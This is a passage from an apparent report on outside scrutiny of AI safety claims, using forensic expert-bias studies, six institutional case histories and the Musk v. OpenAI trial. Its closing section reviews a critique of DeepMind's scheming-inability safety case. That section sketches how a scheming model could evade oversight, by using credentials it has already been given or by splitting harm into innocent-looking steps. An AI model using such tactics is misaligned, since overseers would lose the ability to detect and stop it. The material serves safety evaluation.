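Even so, a 15-minute meeting had a clear effect on experienced professionals, and real experts may deal with a lawyer for months. The experiment can't show which side was closer to the truth, because nobody knew the offenders' correct scores. It also can't separate the effect of the lawyer's arguments from that of the fee or the hope of more work. The hope of more work matters for AI reviews because some reviewers, such as METR, have continuing ties to companies whose models they assess.

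The researchers found nothing in the experts' experience, speciality or attitudes that predicted who would be biased, and the experts couldn't tell either. According to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, all of the experts agreed in follow-up surveys that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were fairly free of it. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. A reviewer's sincere assurance of independence is therefore weak evidence of it.

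### Experts who choose their side

Random assignment showed that working for a side is enough to bias an expert, but it didn't rule out further bias from how lawyers choose experts. In their summary *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) distinguish allegiance, which develops after an expert is hired, from selection, which happens before. The gap in the Texas trials (*d* = 1.03) was larger than in the experiment, as one would expect if both contributed, although 23 trials are too few to be sure.

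Experts also choose whom they work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court in death penalty cases. Most (140) would work for any of them, and 42 would work for none. Another 18 would work only for the defence, or only for the defence and the court. These 18 were the most strongly opposed to the death penalty, averaging 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 9 (higher scores mean more support), compared with 3.3 for those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. The 42 who refused everyone were also more opposed than average, so courts hear less from experts with their views.

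Rules against financial ties don't prevent a company from choosing a reviewer whose views it likes. Someone with no stake in the company can still hold such views, and the company may know this when it chooses.

### How well the effect has held up

Results from later studies are mostly similar but less consistent. Short describes an experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter in which 25 experts judged a police interview with a child. A larger share of the statements made by experts on the prosecution's side favoured the prosecution (*d* = 0.84), and allegiance was clearest when the interview had no blatant faults. In an analysis of 261 Canadian sentencing decisions, prosecution experts' risk scores tended to be higher than the researchers' own, but there were too few defence experts for a firm comparison.

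Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report the newest experiment in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an ambiguous allegation of child abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On average, participants working for the alleged victim's lawyer put the chance that the allegation was true at about 27 out of 100, while those working for the defence put it at 20. This difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). When participants listed the evidence they found most compelling, the defence group chose more that undermined the allegation, and this result was just significant (*p* = 0.047). The two results are about equally strong, so they don't show that allegiance changed which evidence people noticed but not what they believed.

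Otzipka and Volbert also describe a failed replication. Melanie Sauerland and colleagues had induced allegiance using letters from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, but another team found no effect with the same letters. The bias seems real but not universal, and its size probably depends on how ambiguous the evidence is and how strongly the expert identifies with a side.

Attempts to reduce the bias through training or instructions have had little success. Sauerland's team told participants to consider evidence on both sides, and in a further experiment gave them three alternative scenarios, but neither helped. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants filled in a matrix that compared each piece of evidence with three competing explanations, a method that intelligence analysts use, and they were no more balanced than the others. Short gave some participants a description of an expert's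 duty to be impartial and also found no measurable benefit, but that test had only 38 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Whether jurors learn from disagreement

Biased experts would matter less if listeners could work out who had the better argument. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), in *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, tested whether cross-examination helps them do this. Mock jurors in a workplace harassment case heard an expert describe an experiment. The researchers varied how well the experiment measured what it was supposed to measure, as well as superficial cues such as whether other scientists generally accepted the research. The cues affected how valid jurors thought the testimony was, but the quality of the experiment did not, and cross-examination didn't make jurors more sensitive to it.

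Later work was slightly more encouraging. Kovera reports that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, a flaw that is fairly easy to explain, but didn't help them notice that a psychological test was unreliable.

In a 2008 study, Lora Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some jurors read no rebuttal, some read a general one from a prosecution expert, and others read one that addressed the defence expert's methods. Either rebuttal made jurors more likely to convict, whether the research was sound or flawed. Kovera notes in her review for the Association for Psychological Science that the disagreement had made jurors doubt both experts.

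Invented figures show why this is a poor substitute for understanding. Suppose half of all studies presented in court are flawed:

| | Jurors who believe a sound study | Jurors who believe a flawed study | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Critic who helps jurors tell them apart | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Critic who only spreads doubt | 50% | 50% | 50% |

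General doubt reduces belief in the flawed study, so a researcher who tested only flawed evidence would wrongly conclude that jurors had learned to recognize flaws. Jurors lose as much confidence in sound studies, so their overall accuracy doesn't improve unless most studies are flawed. General doubt also weakens the incentive to produce strong evidence. In the disclosure models of Grossman and Milgrom, authors reveal strong evidence because the audience rewards it. Authors who expect any critic to damage strong and weak evidence equally have less reason to run a better test.

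Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 people eligible for jury service a mock trial involving a fingerprint match. Depending on the version, a defence expert explained the general risk of error, argued that the print was too poor to use, or testified that it came from someone else. All three rebuttals weakened the prosecution's evidence, and the two that offered new evidence worked better than the general warning. This shows that a critic can reduce people's trust in a technique they tend to trust too much. But the study didn't compare a sound fingerprint analysis with an unsound one, so it doesn't show whether jurors would still trust a sound match after hearing a rebuttal.

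Angela Jones and Kovera found that an opposing expert did help jurors distinguish good research from bad when the testimony included a visual demonstration of each flaw and an explanation of why it undermined the conclusion. This suggests that critics should show exactly which step in an argument fails, as a well-written defeater does, instead of only saying that they disagree. However, this is a single result with lay jurors, and a company's engineers would need less help with the basics.

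### Neutral, joint and concurrent experts

Judges have long complained about partisan experts. In a 1998 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, the problem judges reported most often was that experts abandoned objectivity and became advocates for the side that hired them. Courts have tried three main remedies.

| Remedy | Who chooses the expert | Who argues the other side |
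|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | The judge | The parties' own experts, if they have any |
| Single joint expert | The parties together, or the court if they can't agree | Usually nobody |
| Concurrent evidence | Each party chooses its own | The opposing expert, face to face |

American judges have long had the power to appoint experts but rarely use it. In Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging's 1993 survey, only about one federal judge in five had ever done so, and about half of those had done it only once. Many judges were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice. This is reassuring if the expert was right, but an appointed expert's mistake may be harder to correct than a partisan's, because people expect an appointed expert to be neutral.

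In England and Wales, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules has governed expert evidence in civil cases since 1999. Under Part 35, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever pays, and the court can order the parties to use a single joint expert. This saves money, particularly in small claims, and removes the pressure on the expert to favour one side. A party with good reason to dispute the joint report can ask permission to consult its own expert, but this adds the cost of another expert.

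A lone neutral expert can also make large errors. If the three-point gap in the allegiance experiment reflects a bias of 1.5 points in each direction, with the same spread of 4.3 points among experts on each side, a single unbiased expert would typically be about 4.3 points away from the average view of all experts. The average of two opposing partisans would typically be only 3.0 points away, because their biases cancel out and their random errors partly do. Two neutral experts would do equally well, so the gain comes from having a second opinion. It disappears if the audience believes only one of the two. Judges may not challenge a lone expert themselves. In a survey of 75 Canadian judges that Short describes, 77% accepted everything in an expert's risk assessment.

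Concurrent evidence, nicknamed "hot tubbing", keeps both experts but changes how they interact. In the Australian version, which Butt describes in *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the United States*, the experts confer before the trial and write a joint report on what they agree and disagree about. They then testify together, with the judge leading the discussion. Pepper, a judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, lists concurrent evidence, joint experts, court-appointed experts and specialist commissioners among the methods the court uses against "adversarial bias".

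Colorado's water courts, which decide disputes over rights to rivers and groundwater, require the first half of this procedure. Opposing experts must meet and try to narrow their differences. *Adversarial Collaboration* (2023) explains that the law assumes scientists will testify according to the norms of science, while the lawyers who hire them expect partisanship. The rule addresses this conflict. A list of agreed points is useful even if neither expert changes their mind, because the judge need not spend time on them and can see exactly where the experts disagree.

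People who have used concurrent evidence generally like it. When Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated it in 2005, its members mostly said the procedure made the experts' opinions easier to compare. England ran a pilot in Manchester's specialist civil courts from 2010. In her interim evaluation, the legal scholar Hazel Genn reported that judges were positive and thought it saved time at trial, but only a handful of cases had finished. The English courts added the procedure to their rules in 2013. These evaluations measured convenience and satisfaction, so we can't tell from them whether judges who found the evidence clearer decided more accurately or just felt more confident.

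Experiments have been less favourable. In a simulation by Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021), clinicians and advanced doctoral students evaluated whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Some worked as traditional opposing experts, and others wrote a joint report and testified concurrently. The format made almost no difference to their opinions (*d* = 0.04), while the gap between prosecution and defence experts was very large (*d* = 1.87). The researchers had classified participants by the side they already leaned towards, so this gap reflects existing views as well as any effect of working for a side. Only 48 of the 93 participants remained by the testimony stage, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

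In *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018) instead tested how testimony affects its audience, using 150 people called for jury service. Neither concurrent testimony, where experts testify together, nor court-appointed experts changed verdicts in an insanity case, and concurrent testimony didn't improve comprehension. Jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defence mattered more. However, Australia doesn't use concurrent evidence in jury trials (Civil Jury Project, 2016). A judge who has read both reports and can ask follow-up questions might benefit where a juror doesn't, but there seems to be no experiment that tests this with judges.

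The evidence therefore supports using concurrent procedures to identify disagreements, but not to eliminate bias. Experts can accurately list what they dispute without coming any closer to agreement.

### What a mock trial leaves out

The participants in these experiments were mock jurors, who have no stake in the claim and give a single verdict. None of the experiments included a party in the position of an AI developer, which wrote the safety claim, sells the product, and decides whether to respond to criticism by rerunning a test, rewriting a paragraph or doing nothing. Their results therefore can't be placed on the outcome scale. Jurors' difficulties with research methods may matter little when the reader is a technical team, but the replies to journal letters show that understanding an objection doesn't guarantee acting on it.

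The experiments also gave everyone the same file. Nobody had to search for evidence, so the experiments can't test Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that two advocates will find more evidence than one investigator would. They also don't measure how much a critic loses when the other side withholds the important documents.

Murrie and Boccaccini's findings were themselves a strong criticism of the forensic mental health profession. They drew on randomised evidence and appeared in a prominent journal, and the experts agreed that the problem existed. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, the findings sent "shock waves" through the field, but it is not clear that they have had any appreciable effect on how its experts work. To learn when institutions do change, as some did over DNA typing and bullet-lead analysis, one has to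 look at real disputes.

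## Case histories of critics who obtained or were refused the data

Six well-known disputes since the 1970s show how institutions behave when critics question a claim whose evidence is hard to check. They concern DNA tests, bullets, nuclear reactors, an antidepressant, a Covid-19 treatment and a method for designing computer chips. Some critics obtained private data, and others never saw it. The grade for each case describes how whoever made or published the claim responded.

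### DNA typing: opposing experts who agreed

In February 1987 someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in their apartment building in the Bronx. Detectives noticed what looked like blood on the watch of a neighbour, Jose Castro, who said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a commercial laboratory, reported that the blood matched Ponce's and that about 1 in 100 million Hispanic people would share her DNA pattern, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *DNA as Evidence* (1990).

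Defendants rarely challenged DNA evidence at the time. In a Virginia murder case, a Lifecodes witness put the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in 705 million. The defence found no expert to dispute the evidence, and the defendant was sentenced to death. Castro's lawyers, Peter Neufeld and Barry Scheck, however, were able to discuss the evidence in his case with leading geneticists at a conference in late 1988 that Lifecodes had helped to pay for, according to the Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017).

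The pretrial hearing lasted 12 weeks. Lifecodes had recorded its experiments on X-ray films, so experts for both sides could check the match themselves. They found that the laboratory had not run the tests needed to explain two stray bands on one film. It had also used one rule to declare a match and a different one to calculate how rare the pattern was. For example, if the margin of error for declaring a match were three times as wide as the margin for counting similar people, each DNA fragment would look about three times rarer than it should, and three independent fragments together would look about 27 times rarer.

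After testifying, four of the experts, from both sides, met and wrote a two-page statement that the evidence was inadequate. The judge did not accept the statement, so the defence recalled two of the prosecution's experts to testify to its substance. They did so despite the allegiance effect, perhaps because the films left little room for interpretation. In August 1989, two years after the laboratory's report, Judge Gerald Sheindlin ruled that the prosecution could use the tests to show that the blood was not Castro's, but not to show that it was Ponce's. Castro pleaded guilty later that year, so the match Lifecodes reported may well have been correct, although its tests had not established it.

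Other courts soon had similar doubts. Minnesota's Supreme Court excluded evidence from another laboratory, Cellmark, which had wrongly matched one pair in a test of 44 samples. With an error rate anywhere near that, it hardly matters whether the odds of a coincidental match are one in a million or one in a billion.

Thompson's *Evaluating the Admissibility of New Genetic Identification Tests* (1993) recounts that supporters of DNA tests said a few scientists were earning large fees by exaggerating problems, while critics said the supporters attacked them instead of listening. In *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992), a National Research Council panel endorsed the technique but called for stricter practice, and said that each side's experts must be able to see everything the other side's experts had relied on. BioWorld (1994) reported that Eric Lander, one of Castro's experts, and Bruce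 Budowle of the FBI had jointly declared the dispute over. National quality standards took effect in October 1998 (reprinted by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General).

The forensic laboratories gave a grade 4 response, keeping the claim that DNA can identify people but changing how they supported it. The Castro case probably sped up work on the standards but did not start it, because an FBI working group on laboratory methods had first met nine months before the ruling.

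### Bullet lead: critics who found other data

From the 1960s, FBI examiners compared the trace elements in bullets from crime scenes with those in suspects' bullets. If two bullets were chemically indistinguishable, examiners testified that they probably came from the same pot of molten lead, and some said the same box of ammunition, according to Science News' *Forensics on Trial*.

William Tobin, a metallurgist at the FBI laboratory, began to doubt its matching of bullets by composition while he still worked there. After retiring, he teamed up with other specialists, but the FBI refused to share its data with them (Gallagher, 2005, *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis*), so they used production records from lead smelters instead. These showed that batches made at different times could have the same composition, which meant a match could be a coincidence. Other work found that the composition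 could vary within a single casting (Los Angeles Times (2003) describes both results).

The FBI defended the method, but in 2002 it commissioned a study from the National Academies. The committee could analyse FBI data that Tobin's team had not seen. It invited the FBI's main critics to appear, but they declined. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) approved of the chemistry but not of the conclusions that examiners drew from it. One uniform batch of lead could yield anything from 12,000 to 35 million small bullets, and a single box could hold bullets from several batches. According to an account of the report reproduced by the National Whistleblower Center, the data did not support any statement that a bullet had come from a particular box. In its own announcement, the FBI first said that its instruments were the best available.

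The FBI suspended the test after the report. *FBI bullet test misses target* (Post, 2005) reports that a New Jersey appeals court reversed a murder conviction that had relied on the test in early 2005. That September, three years after the critics published their main paper, the FBI permanently stopped using the test. Its stated reason was that neither scientists nor manufacturers could say for certain what a match meant, according to *FBI drops controversial bullet tests*. This was a grade 5 response, but the FBI gave up fairly little by making it. The laboratory had run the test in about 2,500 cases, and prosecutors had used the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them.

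Correcting past cases took longer. Solomon (2007) found in *FBI's Forensic Test Full of Holes* that the FBI said it still "firmly supports" the science behind the test when it gave the test up, and that two years later it had taken no steps to alert the defendants in those cases. Just before that article appeared, the FBI (2007) announced a new round of notifications and case reviews, and acknowledged that the reporting had prompted it.

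### The Reactor Safety Study: a regulator that disowned a summary

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated the probability of serious accidents by tracing chains of equipment failures and human errors. The executive summary gave the results in lay language and compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. Supporters of nuclear power widely quoted the summary as evidence that reactors were extremely safe, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979).

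Critics of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) needed little private data because the study included long technical appendices. The study team also invited criticism by circulating a draft in August 1974. Three months later, the government's own regulatory staff responded with detailed comments in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974). The final version included *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* as an appendix. Outside critics were still unconvinced, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study at length.

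In July 1977 the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its instructions included the unusual task of assessing both the earlier criticisms and the study team's answers to them. Authors who know a third party will judge their replies have less reason to answer only the weak objections.

The group reported in September 1978. It supported the general method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In passages quoted by WISE, an anti-nuclear group, it called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents" and said the peer review was defective.

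On January 18, 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the statement to Congress the same day. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979) records an order for the staff to send the review to everyone known to have a copy of the study, and to distribute the study in future only with the review attached. Journal readers rarely get this much help, since most papers that cite a criticised article don't mention the critique.

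This was a grade 5 response, and it came just over three years after publication. The Three Mile Island accident can't explain it, because the accident happened ten weeks later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave up the headline number but kept the technique, probabilistic risk assessment, which it says still plays a major role in its work.

### Study 329: full access and almost no response

In July 2001 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published the results of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents with major depression. The article concluded that the drug was generally well tolerated and effective. The maker, now called GSK, had paid for the trial and held the patient records.

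Critics obtained the evidence in stages. In an internal document from 1998, which became public in early 2004, the company conceded that the trial had not shown that the drug worked and planned to publish the favourable parts. Later that year New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud, and the settlement led the company to post its full trial report online. Also in 2004, American regulators added their strongest warning about suicidal thoughts to antidepressant labels, so doctors had a warning long before the journal acted.

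Independent researchers also obtained access to individual patient records for a reanalysis published in the *BMJ* in 2015. They could view the records only through a remote computer screen, which was so slow that they checked just 93 of the 275 patients' records. According to Gizmodo's *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides*, they found that paroxetine worked no better than a placebo and led to a "clinically significant" increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

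The journal left the article unchanged for another ten years. In 2025 the lawyer George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. Shortly afterward, on September 30, the journal attached an expression of concern to the article. Murgatroyd attributed the notice to his lawsuit, and Peter Doshi, a senior editor at the *BMJ*, called it "devoid of detail" in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

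The notice leaves the article uncorrected, so this is a grade 2 response, after 24 years.

### Surgisphere: a refusal that ended the dispute

On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of about 96,000 hospital patients with Covid-19. It linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were trying, to a higher risk of death. CRSToday Europe reported that several large trials stopped immediately and that the World Health Organization suspended its own. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

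Critics had only the published article, but its numbers looked wrong. For example, it reported more deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had officially recorded by that date. Within a week, more than 100 clinicians and scientists had signed an open letter asking for independent validation, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*.

Desai's three co-authors commissioned an outside audit, with his consent. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or an earlier audit report, saying this would breach confidentiality agreements, and the auditors withdrew. The three co-authors then said they could no longer vouch for the data (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*). *The Lancet* had published a statement of concern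 two days earlier (Healio, 2020, *Lancet retracts controversial hydroxychloroquine COVID19 study on hydroxychloroquine*). The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another article based on Surgisphere's data. Its authors admitted that not all of them had been given access to the data (Potts, *Lancet retracts hydroxychloroquine study*, quoting their notice).

The dispute took 13 days and ended in a grade 5 response. The same journal had taken an average of 150 days just to publish the COMPare team's letters about misreported trials. A pandemic and halted trials made this case urgent, but the co-authors also saved a great deal of time because they treated the refusal as reason enough to abandon the paper and didn't wait for anyone to prove the data false. Large randomised trials soon found that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients, but that did not make Surgisphere's data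 more credible.

### Google's chip-design paper: critics without the training data

The sixth dispute is the closest to the criticism of AI companies. In June 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could lay out the large components of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. A good layout shortens the wires between components. The system learned by trial and error, and practised on earlier chips, a step called pre-training, before it attempted a new one.

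Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tried to reproduce Google's method at the University of California, San Diego. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined their results with those of another team. He concluded that Google's system did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method. He also complained that Google had withheld from the paper important steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to repeat it.

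Google's main reply was that the San Diego team had not tested its method properly, because the team had skipped the pre-training and used much less computing power (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024, *That Chip Has Sailed*). But Google had pre-trained the system on 20 blocks from its own chips and had released neither those designs nor the code for that step. The team said it therefore could not have reproduced the pre-training, Communications of the ACM reported. Both sides may have been right, since a method can fail without pre-training and still work with it. But a company that withholds the training data can then dismiss any failed replication.

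*That Chip Has Sailed* also describes Google's use of the method in three further generations of its AI chips and in a data-centre processor. Deployment is good evidence that Google's engineers find the system useful, but it doesn't show outsiders whether another method would have done as well on the same chips. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results and did not receive them.

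According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, *Nature* released the paper's peer-review file, made several corrections and added an editor's note announcing an investigation. A reviewer who had praised the paper in a *Nature* commentary retracted the commentary. Google says the investigation ended in April 2024 and "found entirely in our favor", in a statement quoted by Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. The journal removed its note that September. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced an addendum with more detail on the method and a pre-trained version of the system. Markov replied that the paper's major problems remained.

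Google added evidence and kept its conclusion, which is a grade 4 response. The response took more than three years. The pre-trained version was a real concession because it let outsiders test the system without Google's private chip designs.

### Lawsuits as a route to private data

The documents from Study 329 show that a lawsuit can force an organisation to release material it could refuse to give a critic who asked by email. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial, a process called discovery. An organisation that ignores a court order to comply risks penalties.

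Discovery has serious limits as a check on safety claims. Someone must have a legal claim, and the documents must be relevant to it. Courts often keep confidential material sealed, and many cases settle before a trial makes anything public. Lawyers also publicise the documents that help their side. The hidden evidence on Study 329 was worse for the company than the published article, as the theory of disclosure predicts, but files selected by plaintiffs' lawyers can't show that hidden evidence is usually worse.

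Musk v. OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, seems to be the closest a court has come to hearing expert testimony on a frontier developer's safety claims. Elon Musk accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others of betraying the organisation's nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). His lawyers argued that OpenAI began as a charity devoted to AI safety and then put profit first. They called one expert on AI itself, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose rate was $5,000 an hour (SecurityWeek).

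Russell described the dangers of advanced AI and the pressure on companies to reach it first. He didn't examine any of OpenAI's safety documents in court. Piedmont Exedra reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety of AI", and she limited his testimony after OpenAI objected. OpenAI's lawyers established in cross-examination that he had not directly evaluated the company's structure or specific safety policies, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. Their point was fair, because an argument that AI races are dangerous doesn't show that a particular company's safeguards fail.

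OpenAI also attacked Musk's motives. Its lawyer suggested that Musk worried about safety mainly when someone else was in control, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* quotes the judge as calling it "ironic" that Musk was building a competing company despite the risks he described.

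The most specific evidence about safety came from Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). An outsider could hardly have learned of this conversation from a system card. But it was one witness's account in a dispute about something else, and no independent expert used it to test a published safety claim. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict is not evidence for or against OpenAI's safety claims, and the case has no grade on the outcome scale.

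### Three explanations for the outcomes

| Case | What critics could see | Who could act on the criticism | Cheapest concession | Time to main response | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA typing | Test films, through the court | Trial judge | Add controls, keep the technique | 2 years after the test report | 4 |
| Bullet lead | Smelter records; a later panel saw FBI data | Courts and the FBI | Drop a little-used test | 3 years after the critics' paper | 5 |
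| Reactor Safety Study | The published study | The regulator | Disown the summary, keep the method | 3 years after publication | 5 |
| Study 329 | Company documents and patient records | The journal | Attach a warning | 24 years after publication | 2 |
| Surgisphere | The published article | Co-authors and journals | Blame the data supplier | 13 days after publication | 5 |
| Chip design | Some of the code, no training data | *Nature* | Publish an addendum | 3 years after publication | 4 |

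Critics' access to private data does not explain these outcomes well. The team that reanalysed Study 329 saw more private evidence than any of the other critics and got the weakest response, while Surgisphere's critics saw none and got the quickest. The six cases don't support the theory that critics with private data should reach grades 4 and 5 more often, though six hand-picked cases can't refute it either. Access did help to establish who was right. After a committee examined the FBI's data, there was little left to dispute about what a bullet match meant, whereas the dispute over Google's chips continued after *Nature* closed its investigation.

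A body with the power to force a response seems to matter more, although power alone isn't enough. The psychiatry journal could have retracted Study 329 in any year since 2001. It matters more who loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. Because Lifecodes had not run the necessary tests, the prosecution could not tell a jury that the blood matched. Surgisphere's paper was retracted because the company refused to release its data. The reactor regulator stopped relying on a number that its reviewers could neither confirm nor correct. Study 329 and the chip paper, however, would stand unless their critics proved them wrong. Under Shin's theory, the better-informed party should bear the burden of proof, and the institutions that applied this rule in these cases conceded more to critics.

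What an institution concedes depends partly on whether it has an easy alternative to giving up its main position. The forensic laboratories kept DNA typing, the FBI still stood by the chemistry, the regulator kept its method, and Google kept its conclusion. But institutions don't always make even easy concessions promptly. The psychiatry journal could have attached a warning with little effort, and did so only after someone sued.

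Whether the critics were independent made no obvious difference, although their opponents often attacked their independence. Tobin had worked for the FBI, two of the experts who helped undermine the DNA evidence had testified for the prosecution, and Markov worked for a company that sells chip-design software, as Goldie and colleagues pointed out. These ties gave critics expertise as well as possible motives. Tobin knew how examiners used the bullet test, and the FBI could no longer threaten his job after he retired.

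This analysis relies on hindsight. Someone who knows how a dispute ended can usually find an easy way out that the institution took, and can more easily identify who had the burden of proof once one side has lost. A better test would record the easiest concession the institution could make before it replies. For an AI developer, that would usually mean rewording a summary or repeating a test, since delaying a profitable model costs far more. If the pattern holds, outside criticism should produce many more responses at grades 3 and 4 than at grade 5.

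### Sound criticism that nobody remembers

Four of the six cases ended in a retraction, an abandoned test, a withdrawn endorsement or new national standards. This is a poor estimate of how often criticism succeeds, because people are more likely to write histories of disputes that changed something. Suppose critics make 1,000 sound objections and 50 succeed. If one success in five becomes famous but only one failure in a hundred does, there will be about 10 famous cases of each. Someone who reads only those cases would think sound criticism works about half the time, when it works 5% of the time.

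Ignored criticism rarely leaves a public record, but in the case of Study 329 it did. Some of the journal's peer reviewers questioned how well the drug worked and how the manuscript reported its side effects. The journal published the article in 2001 without resolving their concerns, and the *BMJ* reanalysis later supported the reviewers on both points. Peer reviews are normally confidential, and outsiders learned of these only because lawyers suing the drug's maker obtained the files.

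## Criticism of AI safety documents from public information

Most outside critics of AI safety documents see only what the developer publishes, much like readers who write letters to journals. The most thorough critique of this kind seems to be the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other critics have graded many companies at once, condemned a company as a whole, or complained that a promised document was missing.

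### Six reviewers and one safety case

DeepMind argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing its own aims. It cited Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor performance on tests of these abilities as evidence that the model lacked at least one of them.

Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, dated April 27, 2026. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers saw no internal files. METR's reviewers had much closer contact with Anthropic when they assessed its risk reports.

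The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for checking safety arguments that aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, to avoid influencing the others. The team then checked what the case covered, mapped the ways a model could cause harm, and went through the argument step by step looking for defeaters. Two members each took one branch of the argument and criticised each other's findings. Throughout, the team tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the tendency of a safety case's writers to look for support.

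DeepMind had already acknowledged 10 of the 20 defeaters in the published list, including that AI systems may act too fast for people to check and that economic pressure may weaken oversight. The reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its reasoning. But DeepMind kept its conclusion without estimating how much risk remained from the doubts it had acknowledged or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

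Several of the new defeaters concern how a model's surroundings can help it. A model doesn't need to work out how to reach a sensitive system if an engineer has already given it the password. It also doesn't need much stealth if it can split a harmful plan into small actions that each look innocent.

### Two accidents as counter-examples

The claim that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth relies on a comparison with human employees. According to this argument, ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or case studies supporting the historical premise, and cited two accidents as evidence against it.

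In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to a critical system caused the damage without stealth when the usual checks failed.

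The second example is weaker than it looks because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own financial threshold for "severe harm". DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind could also answer that both events were accidents, while its safety case is about deliberate harm. This reply would help only a little, because a saboteur could disguise an attack as a mistake and send it through the same gap in the checks. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore a counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it, although one accident can't show how often an AI would find such a gap.

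### What the tests support

For each set of test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show the tested kinds of stealth and awareness. They found only weak support for the claims that matter for deployment, which were that the model was not stealthy or aware enough to do harm in real use.

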